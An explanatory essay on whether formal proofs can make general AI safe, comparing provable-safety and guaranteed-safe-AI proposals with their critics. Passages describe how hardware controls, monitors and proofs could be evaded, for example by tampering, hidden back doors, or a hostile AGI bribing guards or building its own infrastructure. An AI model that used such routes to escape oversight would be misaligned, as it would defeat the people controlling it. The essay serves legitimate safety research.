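# Can Provable Safety Scale to General AI? The Debate over Formal Guarantees

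## What the dispute is about

Formal verification means proving, in a way a machine can check, that a precisely described system has a precisely stated property. Engineers have used it for decades on chip designs and small, critical pieces of software. In the last few years, some AI researchers have proposed basing the safety of advanced AI on it. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a human expert, and the more capable systems that may follow. Under their approach, called provable safety, a powerful AI should act only where a proof shows that stated safety requirements hold. Other researchers, including some who favor and use formal verification, doubt that such a proof could cover enough of the real world to be called a guarantee.

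Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of the organisation Beneficial AI Research, made the boldest claim for the idea. In the abstract of *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they call it "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". They argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They are a little more cautious later in the paper, where they write that the approach is "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk and, in the summary, that it "may be" the only guaranteed solution.

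Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library that he estimates about a million developers use. He began his short talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) by saying "I am not against formal verification". He objected to exaggerated claims about it. Someone who proves an AI safe relative to a model of the world, he argued, must still persuade everybody else that the model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit".

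### Proof and testing

Suppose a programmer writes a one-line program that removes the minus sign from a whole number. It returns *x* if *x* is zero or more, and −*x* otherwise. She wants the result never to be negative. She tries 5, −7 and 0 and gets 5, 7 and 0, which shows only that the program works on those three inputs.

She proves the property by cases. If *x* is zero or more, the program returns *x*, which is not negative. If *x* is below zero, it returns −*x*, which is positive. Neither case depends on a particular number, so the proof covers all of them.

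The proof assumes that a computer can represent every whole number, but many programs store a whole number in 32 bits, which limits it to the range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart, and in Java, negating it returns the same negative number. A verification tool that models 32-bit arithmetic would reject the second case, where the program negates *x*, and could point to the input that fails. The programmer can then repair the program or add a condition to the specification that *x* must be greater than −2,147,483,648. With that condition, the proof holds for each of the remaining 4,294,967,295 inputs. A million random tests would have had about one chance in 4,300 of finding the input that fails.

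An experienced tester would try the extremes of the range, and a computer could run all four billion cases. But a program with two such inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second. The length of the proof need not grow nearly as fast as the number of combinations.

The example also shows that a proof guarantees only that the program meets the specification the programmer wrote, assuming the machine behaves as she described it. The first argument was a valid proof about ideal whole numbers, but it was wrong about the machine. Hatfield-Dodds raises the same problem with neural networks, whose arithmetic people are tempted to treat as exact. And a program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy the specification just as well.

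Testing an AI system leaves more room for error than testing arithmetic, because the possible inputs include anything a person might type or a camera might see. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. They infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without failing about 37% of the time. The inference also stops holding when conditions change, for instance if other motorists get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Testing is even less reliable against an adversary who deliberately searches for inputs that make the system fail. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways around its precautions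 within a day.

### The parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and Skalse had fifteen co-authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. They gave the name guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) to a family of proposals that share three components: a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. To see what each component does, suppose an AI has written a new control program for the lift in an office block, meant to cut waiting times.

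A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, or of how probable a bad outcome is allowed to be. For the lift, it might be that the doors open only when the car is level with a floor. Someone could write this specification without having seen the control program, and it doesn't cover waiting times.

But the control program only sends signals, so a proof about the doors also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of what may happen in the world as a result of the AI's output. Here it would describe how the motor, the brake and the floor sensors respond. It could allow for any load between zero and ten passengers without predicting how many will get in. Without a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, one can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes.

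The *verifier* is the procedure that checks the output or system against the specification, relative to the world model. It works roughly like a building inspector who checks the plans for a lift using the regulations and engineering tables, instead of riding the lift a thousand times. A guarantee in the GS AI sense can be probabilistic. For example, a verifier might establish that the chance of a door opening between floors stays below some tiny figure per year.

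When the verifier succeeds by producing a proof, it can issue a *proof certificate*, a record that a small, trusted program can check, so no one has to trust whoever produced it. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, just as a sudoku may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker is about 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They would therefore let an AI write the code and the proof of its correctness, but never the proof-checker.

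Finally, the *gatekeeper* is a component that lets an AI's output take effect only if it passes the required check. The lift's computer would load the new control program if it came with a valid certificate, and would otherwise keep running the old one. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro explained that the AI may compute a solution by any method, but must supply a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks this proof before letting the solution take effect.

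The lift is an easy case because engineers understand the machinery, the bad outcome can be stated in one sentence, and the AI's output is a single program. A general AI might produce medical advice, software, business plans and instructions for other machines, and the specification and the world model would have to cover all of them.

### How the argument has run so far

Tegmark and Omohundro published their paper in September 2023. The GS AI paper followed in May 2024. It had a wider group of authors and took a more graduated position. It grades specifications, world models and verifiers by how much safety each would give if it worked, and it describes the approaches as a portfolio of complementary research.

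In the main written critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the most worrying AI threats play out in a physical and social world that nobody can model well enough. FAR.AI, a research organisation, published Hatfield-Dodds's talk that October. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the GS AI paper, replied to both critics in early 2025.

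By then Ammann was also helping to run the best-known attempt to build such a system, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), under David "davidad" Dalrymple, first author of the GS AI paper. In November 2025, Dalrymple redirected the programme from training specialised AI systems towards a broader set of verification tools (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Ammann has since become director of the programme, which has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. So those defending the idea in print have largely also been deciding what to fund, and they have had to revise their plans in public.

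### Can it be done, would anyone use it, is it worth trying?

The two claims at the head of this section are compatible. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that only a proof could provide a guarantee against a superhuman adversary. Hatfield-Dodds holds that the proposed proofs will not provide one. Both may be right, in which case nobody will have a guarantee. In much of the debate, people misunderstand each other because they switch between asking whether such guarantees are possible for general AI, whether developers would adopt them, and whether researchers should be working on them now.

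Whether formal guarantees are possible depends less on the proofs than on the specification and the world model. Critics accept that people can verify software, but they disagree with advocates about harm in the world outside the computer, where the answer varies with the domain. Ammann thinks guaranteed safe (GS) AI suits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but does not think it is a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open. She hopes to reach general coverage by producing many narrow applications from one common workflow. That would be a considerable achievement, but it would not guarantee the safety of a single AI that does whatever its users ask.

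Even a sound guarantee could go unused, because adoption depends on cost, performance and law. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software, whether written by hand or by AI, to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that an algorithm extracted from a neural network and rewritten as verified code will lose no performance. In any case, they do not want to leave adoption to the market, and they want rules requiring powerful hardware to block code that carries no proof.

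Whether to do the research now depends on its cost, its chance of success, and the value of partial results. Ammann argues that GS AI deserves serious investment, but says explicitly that she is not claiming it will definitely succeed. Someone who thinks full success is quite unlikely could still agree with her, provided that partial results, such as verified software for the power grid, would justify much of the effort.

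Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's essay, complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but to current or near-future AI when arguing that rigorous guarantees are needed. He granted that these are often different advocates. The complaint is fair, because a verified grid controller would be weak evidence about a system that converses with people. But critics have blurred the terms too. Dickson takes most advocates to be promising failure rates of zero, whereas the definition in the GS AI paper also allows an upper limit on the probability of harm.

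### The views in between

Hardly anyone in the debate takes the same side on all of these questions. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the GS AI paper took shape and was offered co-authorship. He wants safety research to include formal methods, but he calls GS AI vaporware. Dickson expects code verification to matter a great deal as AI systems start to run power plants and water treatment works, but he advises looking elsewhere for protection against the most serious threats.

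Commenters on the two essays offer some of the most useful intermediate positions. One, writing under Dickson's essay, is a self-described "great proponent" of proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a proof of its own properties. This commenter thinks that extensions of current techniques could prove a program's complete behaviour, but cannot see how to prove that the same program will never trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. Such a proof would have to cover everything the program might ever interact with. Another commenter, under Ammann's essay, agrees with most of Hatfield-Dodds's talk but works on GS AI anyway. They hope that guarantees for each module, and for the connections between modules, will confine any remaining error to the specification or the world model. They also regard GS AI as one of several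 layers of defence, and remark that this makes "guaranteed" a misnomer.

Omohundro has described a narrower goal than the 2023 paper's title implies. When a reader of Dickson's essay asked whether he thought one could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, Omohundro answered that his focus was on infrastructure: software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, and hardware that leaks no signals. The reader welcomed this as a supplement to other safety work but objected that a hostile AGI could secretly build its own infrastructure. Omohundro conceded that the problem was potentially huge. He wrote that his long-term designs require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and that he expects the period before it exists to be the most dangerous.

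## What a safety guarantee says and what it leaves out

The guarantees described so far all have the same logical form: if the world behaves as the model *M* allows and the running system is the one the proof describes, then the property *S* holds. In the probabilistic version, *S* fails with probability at most *e*. The proof establishes only that the conclusion follows from the two assumptions. People have to establish the assumptions by other means, mostly measurement, inspection and experience.

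Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) has the same structure, combining four mathematical objects. The *policy* gives the AI's choice of action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of observations and actions. The *world model* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. Because it returns a set, it can leave some things open instead of assigning probabilities to them. The *specification* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model, and the *verifier* computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies as GS AI if the verifier's result falls within a permitted range.

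The real world is not one of the four objects. A separate requirement addresses it: the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. The verifier cannot check this because it has access only to the model.

### The tank

A water tank contains 90 units and may hold at most 100. An AI proposes to pump in 3 units an hour for two hours. The world model allows for a disturbance, such as rain, of up to 1 unit an hour. The highest level the model allows after *t* hours is 90 + 3*t* + *t*, or 98 at the end of the second hour. That is below 100, so the verifier approves the plan. The proof covers every pattern of rain within the limit, including patterns that nobody has simulated.

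Then heavy rain raises the disturbance to 3 units an hour, above the model's limit. The water rises by 6 units an hour, passes 100 after an hour and forty minutes, and reaches 102. The proof contains no mistake, and the checker would accept it again after the flood, because the proof covers only disturbances of up to 1 unit an hour.

The tank can also overflow in ordinary weather if the pump differs from the one in the proof. Suppose the pump delivers 5 units an hour when the controller sets it to 3. If rain adds 1 unit an hour, the level again reaches 102.

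A proof might show that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make harmful DNA. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson asks how the owner would know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no defects or back doors. He thinks people who use a chatbot over the internet have no way of knowing this about the system they are using. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann replies that cryptographic methods can tie a certificate to a particular system, though she accepts that this requires trusting that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues mention. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware, which would help, but those proofs would also rest on a model of the hardware.

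A correct and useful proof can leave most of the risk uncovered. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs in the lander's software would not cause it to fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what the software would do on a computer with a defective transistor. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

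### Adding up the doubt

We can express doubt about the model as a probability and add it to the proved failure rate, *e*. Let *d* be the probability that the model is wrong, meaning that the world does something the model rules out. In a real failure, either the model is right and *S* fails anyway, with probability at most *e*, or the model is wrong and *S* fails, with probability at most *d*. So the probability of a real failure is at most *e* + *d*. We can also include in *d* the probability that the running system doesn't match its description.

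Suppose the verifier has proved that a plan fails with probability at most one in a million (*e*), and the modellers think there is a 1% chance that their model is wrong (*d*). The bound on real failure is then 1.0001%, and 99.99% of it comes from doubt about the model. Better verification could lower the bound only to 1%, even if it brought *e* down to zero, while halving *d* would almost halve the bound.

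The upper bound may be far above the true failure rate, because it counts every error in the model as a failure. In the tank, a disturbance of 2 units an hour would have been outside the model, but the water would have stopped at exactly 100 without overflowing. This is less reassuring against an adversary, since someone who wants the tank to overflow will look for errors that cause it to. Anyone with a proof-checker can confirm *e*, but somebody has to estimate *d* by judgement.

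The risk that the model is wrong also accumulates over time. Dalrymple and colleagues state in a footnote that if the model has a probability of at most *p* of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe for *n* steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one-hour steps and a *p* of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99.8% over a day but only about 42% over a year, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases.

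To make guarantees more reliable, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. If the verifier used the same world model each time, the hourly risks would accumulate just as they would without renewals. Renewals reduce *d* only if someone uses them to compare the world model with what happened and correct it.

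A world model can also represent some of its own uncertainty. If the modellers include a 1% chance of heavy rain, then heavy rain counts towards *e* instead of *d*, though anything they didn't think to include still counts towards *d*. With the rain included, the AI's plan might have a proved failure rate of 1% instead of one in a million, which looks worse but gives the operator more information. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that models should represent their uncertainty in this way, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This is part of their answer to the charge that the world is too complex to model. Modellers can also make a model deliberately cautious, but this means rejecting more plans.

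### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5, with 5 the safest. At grade 0 there is no model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Grade 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Grade 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. Grade 3 is for causal models that human experts have fully audited, even if an AI helped write them. At grade 4, the model has been formally verified as a sound simplification of the fundamental laws of physics. Grade 5 has no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world. The tank plan could never reach grade 5, since it would fail in a possible world where it rains 50 units an hour. A single system can mix grades, with rigorous models of its sensors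 and weaker ones of the people around it.

The scale for specifications runs from 0, for no specification, to 7, for a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. Grade 1 is for the intuitions of a panel of human judges, and grade 2 is for rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. Grade 3 is for hand-written rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, such as the tank's limit of 100 units. Grade 4 is for a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts in the physical world. Grade 5 is for specifications that an AI has assembled from parts that people have audited, and grade 6 is for hand-written specifications of safety in a comprehensive sense. A high grade on another scale cannot make up for a low one here. Even a flawless proof about the tank's level covers only the level, and whether anyone could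 write down harm in general is a separate dispute.

The verifier scale runs from 0 to 10. Grade 0 involves no testing, and grades 1 to 5 cover different kinds of testing. Testers might try whatever occurs to them (1), use a standard set of tests (2), randomise the tests (3), or run a program that searches for inputs that break the system, either from the outside (4) or with a view of its internal states (5). Grades 6 and 7 add an assurance that the search would cover every possible input if it ran for ever. Grade 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Grade 9 requires a proved upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero in an ordinary yes-or-no proof. Grade 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for humans to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at grade 8 or above.

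Ammann gives examples of the kinds of proof. A yes-or-no proof might establish that two subsystems will never operate at the same time. A proved bound might be that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C during operation. A proof of convergence would establish that a computation would arrive at a correct bound if it ran for long enough. The current estimate of that bound might be 1%, but that figure would be unproved.

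A bound on a risk differs from an estimate that converges to it, as the tank example shows. Suppose that, according to the model, one two-hour period in 10,000 brings a cloudburst that overfills the tank. A program that simulates 1,000 two-hour periods will miss the cloudburst about nine times in ten, and its estimate of the risk will then be zero. A mathematician can prove that the estimate will settle at one in 10,000 as the program keeps running, but the operator can't tell from that proof alone how far off the estimate is today.

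Statisticians have a formula for the error when runs are random and independent. After 1,000 such runs without an overflow, they can say with 95% confidence that the overflow rate is below about 0.3%. Grade 8 requires a formula of this kind, but the more elaborate methods that large models need may not have one.

Ammann calls the proof of convergence weaker because the current estimate may have missed some possibilities. She places it at grades 6 and 7, below the line she and her co-authors drew for strong guarantees. But the definition in their joint paper accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", which is a proof of convergence. A system can therefore count as "guaranteed safe" without what they call a strong guarantee.

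### What "provable" and "guaranteed" promise

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both complain that advocates exaggerate. Dickson wrote that most advocates believe they can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world, and that he would find it much more reasonable if they wanted only rough estimates. One commenter objected that this was unfair to the GS AI paper, in which the specification can be a limit on the probability of harm. Ammann cited the comment and made the same point. She considers the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy, and denies that GS AI promises "100% safety".

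Dickson has a good case about the 2023 paper, though. In it, Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants to be sure their AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. They compare the limits that verified hardware places on software to immutable laws of physics, and they call mathematical proof the source of "the only absolutely trustable information". It's hard to read these statements as claims about small probabilities. However, their list of research problems at the end does include finding ways to prove that undesirable outcomes "have probabilities below specified limits".

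Their slogan that no AI can do what is provably impossible is true of mathematics, but a level of 102 is provably impossible in the model of the tank, and the real tank reached it. In a later comment under Dickson's essay, Omohundro wrote more carefully of designing systems so that "adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria". This guarantee is again conditional, since an adversary outside the specified class could still break the criteria.

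Another commenter under the same essay thought Dickson had criticised the more extreme claims of Tegmark and Omohundro "somewhat reasonably, though very uncharitably", and had then assumed that Dalrymple's approach was essentially the same. That seems right, but replying that GS AI promises only a small *e* does not answer Dickson's objection, which does not depend on the number being exactly zero. He points out that an estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will produce a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. He also notes that Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect adversaries who will search for any weakness. Against such adversaries, a useful bound has to be close to zero, which requires both *d* and *e* to be close to zero.

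Hatfield-Dodds raised a different difficulty in the comments on Ammann's essay. He thinks monitoring AI systems for anomalies while they run is an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but when a guarantee depends on a model, monitoring can check whether the model still holds. An hour into the AI's plan, the tank's model allows a level of at most 94. In the heavy rain a gauge would show 96, and the operator would still have time to stop the pump. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitoring in their design, together with a trustworthy backup controller for systems that cannot safely be switched off, such as a moving car. They also recommend "defence in depth", the engineering practice of using several layers of protection.

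This raises the question of whether one layer among several should be called guaranteed. Safety engineers often compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. The commenter on Ammann's essay who works on GS AI and thinks "guaranteed" is a misnomer had given a talk presenting GS AI as a source of some of the slices. Ammann answered that she did not think of GS AI this way, and asked the commenter to make the case for it. The commenter replied that anything short of a panacea is Swiss cheese. A later participant took Ammann to mean that GS AI is not itself a Swiss cheese approach, and added that it is a separate question whether the overall portfolio of protections is one.

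Much of this disagreement goes away once the condition is explicit. A valid yes-or-no proof allows no exceptions within its model, but it guarantees protection in the real world only where the model is correct. "Guaranteed relative to a stated model" would be accurate, but readers who see only "guaranteed" will expect more.

Additional safeguards can catch some of the failures that the guarantee doesn't cover. If the tank's model is wrong 1% of the time and a monitor fails 1% of the time, both fail together only once in 10,000 times, provided the monitor is no more likely to fail when the model is wrong. But if the engineers fitted their rain model to readings from a faulty gauge, and the monitor relies on the same gauge, the monitor may miss nearly all of the model's errors.

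## The case that proof is the only reliable path

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a world with AGI might turn out to be safe without any proofs. They want people to have very good reason to be confident of safety, even if some of the AIs, or some of the people using them, are hostile. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An adversary far more capable than people will find any flaw in a system.
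2. Testing can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain.
3. No intelligence can do what is provably impossible.
4. So only a proof that harm is impossible can protect people from such an adversary.

### What the argument assumes

A superhuman adversary might not find every flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro write only that a sufficiently powerful AGI "may well" find one. The adversary also needs access to the system and enough computing power, and some flaws are beyond any realistic search. For example, anyone who guesses a 128-bit encryption key can read the message. But unless the cipher has a shortcut to discover, even a superhuman adversary would have to try keys one by one, and trying them all would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second.

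Their own proposal relies on this exception. Their proposed hardware would check digital signatures, and some string of bits would always forge a given signature. An AI that found every flaw would find that string. Cryptographers typically prove only that forging a signature is as hard as a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A more defensible premise is that the adversary will find any flaw that is feasible to find, including many that people would miss.

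The limits of testing described earlier apply to any system with too many possible inputs to test. Dalrymple and colleagues add that someone could plant a back door in a neural network that is extremely hard to detect without knowing the trigger. This is a good reason to distrust testing, and even a very capable stranger might never find such a flaw.

As the flooded tank showed, whether something in the physical world is provably impossible depends on the description used in the proof. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked for harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection to this kind of goal, which is that such a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

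Omohundro raised a more practical worry in the discussion under his and Goldhaber's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024). Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but if an adversary interferes with the beams' manufacture, the engineers' calculations will be wrong for the beams they receive. He concludes that formal models must also cover the ways their assumptions could fail.

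Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if testing and proof are the only options. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers did not need machine-checked proofs to achieve this. The comparison is imperfect, however, because AI safety measures may have to withstand an intelligent opponent, and few bridges do.

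The argument also does not ensure that anyone can produce the right proof. Tegmark and Omohundro take cryptography as their model, because cryptographers state exactly what an attacker can do and prove that the attack fails. But a commenter with past experience of such proofs wrote that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and then discover a mistake in the proof or in the definition of "secure". They have needed decades to refine definitions of concepts that seem much simpler than the safety of an AI.

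### Code, chips and contracts

The proposal starts with *proof-carrying code*, programs that come with their own proofs. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s for modest properties such as type safety, which means a program never mistakes one kind of data for another. In Tegmark and Omohundro's version, people write a specification, and an AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it. The computer checks the proof before running the program and can store the result, so it needs to check each program only once. If someone later alters the program, either the proof still covers the new version or the check fails.

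This achieves little if the user can switch off the check, so Tegmark and Omohundro want to build it into the equipment. *Provably compliant hardware* can operate only within a formal specification. One example is a GPU (the type of chip that runs most advanced AI) that cannot run code without a valid proof. A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking each action before a machine performs it. A *provable meta-contract* governs how people may create or change other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote.

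They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. Under their scheme, the design software would have to prove that the design was safe for humans. The data centre's chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate without proofs of safety. Any one of these checks could stop the attack. But the hardware checks would not help if the group found an older synthesiser and ordinary drones, so the scheme needs nearly universal coverage. Some checks are also much harder than others, since it is much easier to specify where a drone may fly than which viruses are harmless.

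Some of the most promising contracts avoid defining harm. A chip could stop working after an expiry date or outside a permitted area. It could also require a "crypto drip", a steady supply of digital tokens that expire soon after a regulator issues them. The regulator could shut down every AI that depended on these tokens by withholding new ones. The proof would have to cover the chip's clock and its token check, but not the AI's reasoning, however complicated.

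All of this assumes that nobody can get around the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose fitting each device with sensors for conditions such as temperature, radiation and pressure, and erasing its cryptographic keys when the sensors detect tampering. They acknowledge that an attacker could disable a device by triggering its sensors deliberately. They also describe an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip, and a rare instruction charges it until it opens a back door. To prevent this, they would also protect the factories. Their list of open problems includes proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack.

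Tegmark and Omohundro prefer hardware to human guards partly because an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the guards. It could presumably try the same methods on the people who vote to change a contract. They concede that no amount of technical safety work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

### Getting knowledge out of a neural network

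Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. Omohundro illustrated the difficulty in the discussion under *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. Suppose a verifier knows only that *x* lies between 0 and 1 and must find limits for *x* − *x*. The simplest method treats the two *x*'s as if they could differ, so it gives limits of −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Better methods avoid this particular error, but another participant expected that, in a large language model, such errors would grow until the limits excluded nothing.

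The plan is therefore to train a network to find a good method, then run that method as an ordinary program. Networks learn well because a computer can calculate how a slight change to each of their internal numbers would affect the error, then adjust them all to reduce it. Ordinary programs can't be adjusted this way, so finding a good one directly means searching through a vast number of candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from the switch because a network has no further advantage once it has found a good method.

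An AI might write out its own knowledge as code, as physicists do when they write a formula for the motion of a falling object. Tegmark and Omohundro concede this may require an AI that has already reached human level, which some researchers think would be too late. Alternatively, a separate AI could examine the network's internal values and reconstruct its method, which would automate mechanistic interpretability. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as an alternative to their own approach and suspect it may be harder. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so it may be easier to make a model of the world understandable than a skilled AI.

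Tegmark reported success on one toy problem. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated procedure then analyzed the network and generated a Python program that did the same thing. They used Dafny, a program verification language, to prove that this program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

Addition is close to the best case, because the correct answer has an exact definition and the method is short. Nobody has an exact definition of a good translation, so a verifier could not prove a comparable theorem about a program extracted from a translation network. It might still prove something narrower, such as that the program never opens a network connection. Tegmark also expects that most of the numbers in a large language model store facts. If developers could move those facts into a database, the algorithm left to verify would be much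 smaller.

### Models that anyone can download

The argument for putting limits in hardware is most persuasive for open models, whose makers publish the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Anyone with suitable equipment can run and retrain such a model, so later users can undo any safety training its maker did. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights leaked within a week.

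Omohundro has since made this one of his main arguments. He sees value in safety training and in having testers attack a model, but says these measures "do nothing to address the hundreds of millions of open source AIs" that nearly match the best closed ones. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* similarly argues that nearly all the defences proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, assume that bad actors do not have a model's weights. The paper puts the lag between open models and the best closed ones at only 6 to 12 months.

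This is a strong argument against relying on safety training alone. But attaching a proof to the model would not help either, because whoever has the weights can discard the proof. The only limits that still apply are outside the model, in chips that cannot run it or targets it cannot break into. Tegmark and Omohundro propose both. Chips already in use have no such limits, so until they become obsolete, protection has to come mainly from making targets secure.

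Another response is to release fewer models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models openly only when credible evidence shows that the risks can be effectively mitigated. That could slow the spread of dangerous models, though it could not recall weights people have already downloaded.

### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro says that every safe system can be proved safe, because Gödel's completeness theorem assures a formal proof of any safety property that "actually holds for a system". If he were right, a system for which no such proof exists would always have a flaw.

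The theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929, is that in ordinary (first-order) logic a statement has a proof from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in all their models. A model is any situation, real or imaginary, in which the axioms hold. Suppose the axioms are that Anna is taller than Ben, that Ben is taller than Carl, and that if one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third. Anna is then taller than Carl in every model, so there is a proof that she is. The axioms do not mention Dora. She may actually be shorter than Carl, but in some models she is taller, so there is no proof from these axioms that she is shorter.

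The same thing can happen with a safety property. If the water tank's engineers put no limit on rainfall in their axioms, they cannot prove that the tank will never overflow. Some model of the axioms contains a flood, but the real tank may never face one, and an adversary may be unable to cause one.

Adding more axioms will not always close the gap. Suppose a program with unlimited memory works through all the consequences of the standard axioms of mathematics and sounds an alarm if it ever derives 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the alarm will never sound. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the alarm stays silent. One could add their consistency as a further axiom, but a program that searched the enlarged set would raise the same problem. This does not contradict the completeness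 theorem, because the axioms also have models containing "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models, the alarm sounds at a step numbered by one of these larger "numbers", which no real computer can reach.

Tegmark and Omohundro note in their paper that even the largest computers have only a finite number of states, a qualification Omohundro left out of his comment. With this qualification, the claim holds for a computer whose behaviour is fully specified. One can list every state the computer could reach and check that none is unsafe, and the completed list is a proof that doesn't require the completeness theorem.

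A proof that lists every possible state of a system may be impossibly long. A memory of 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many systems have much shorter proofs, but nothing ensures that every safe system has one. An adversary also has limited resources, so a system without a practical proof may have no flaw that anyone could find.

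The best repair is to drop the claim about all safe systems and build only systems that have been proved safe. For example, suppose a program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, repeating this until the result is 1. Mathematicians believe that this procedure always stops, but nobody has proved it. A programmer can easily prove that the program stops if she adds a counter that ends the run after 10,000 steps, though it will then give up on some numbers it could have handled.

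In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Omohundro writes that an AI that cannot supply the required proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". This rule will exclude some safe systems. Whether the remaining systems would be useful enough is an engineering question that Gödel's theorems do not settle.

### How much the advocates claim

Omohundro has continued to make the strong claim since the 2023 paper. He has written that the general approach is "not optional" and that formal modelling is "the only practical way" to be assured that infrastructure can withstand AI attacks. When a commenter asked how such work could be an alternative to pausing AI development, he replied that he would welcome a pause if it were possible. He had signed an open letter calling for one but doubted that the letter had slowed anyone down. He thought a pause would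 have lasting value only if people used the time to build provable safety.

In their 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues argue more moderately that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. In the abstract they promise to argue for the "necessity" of the approach, but in the conclusion they say only that it "may be necessary". They also accept that it may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees.

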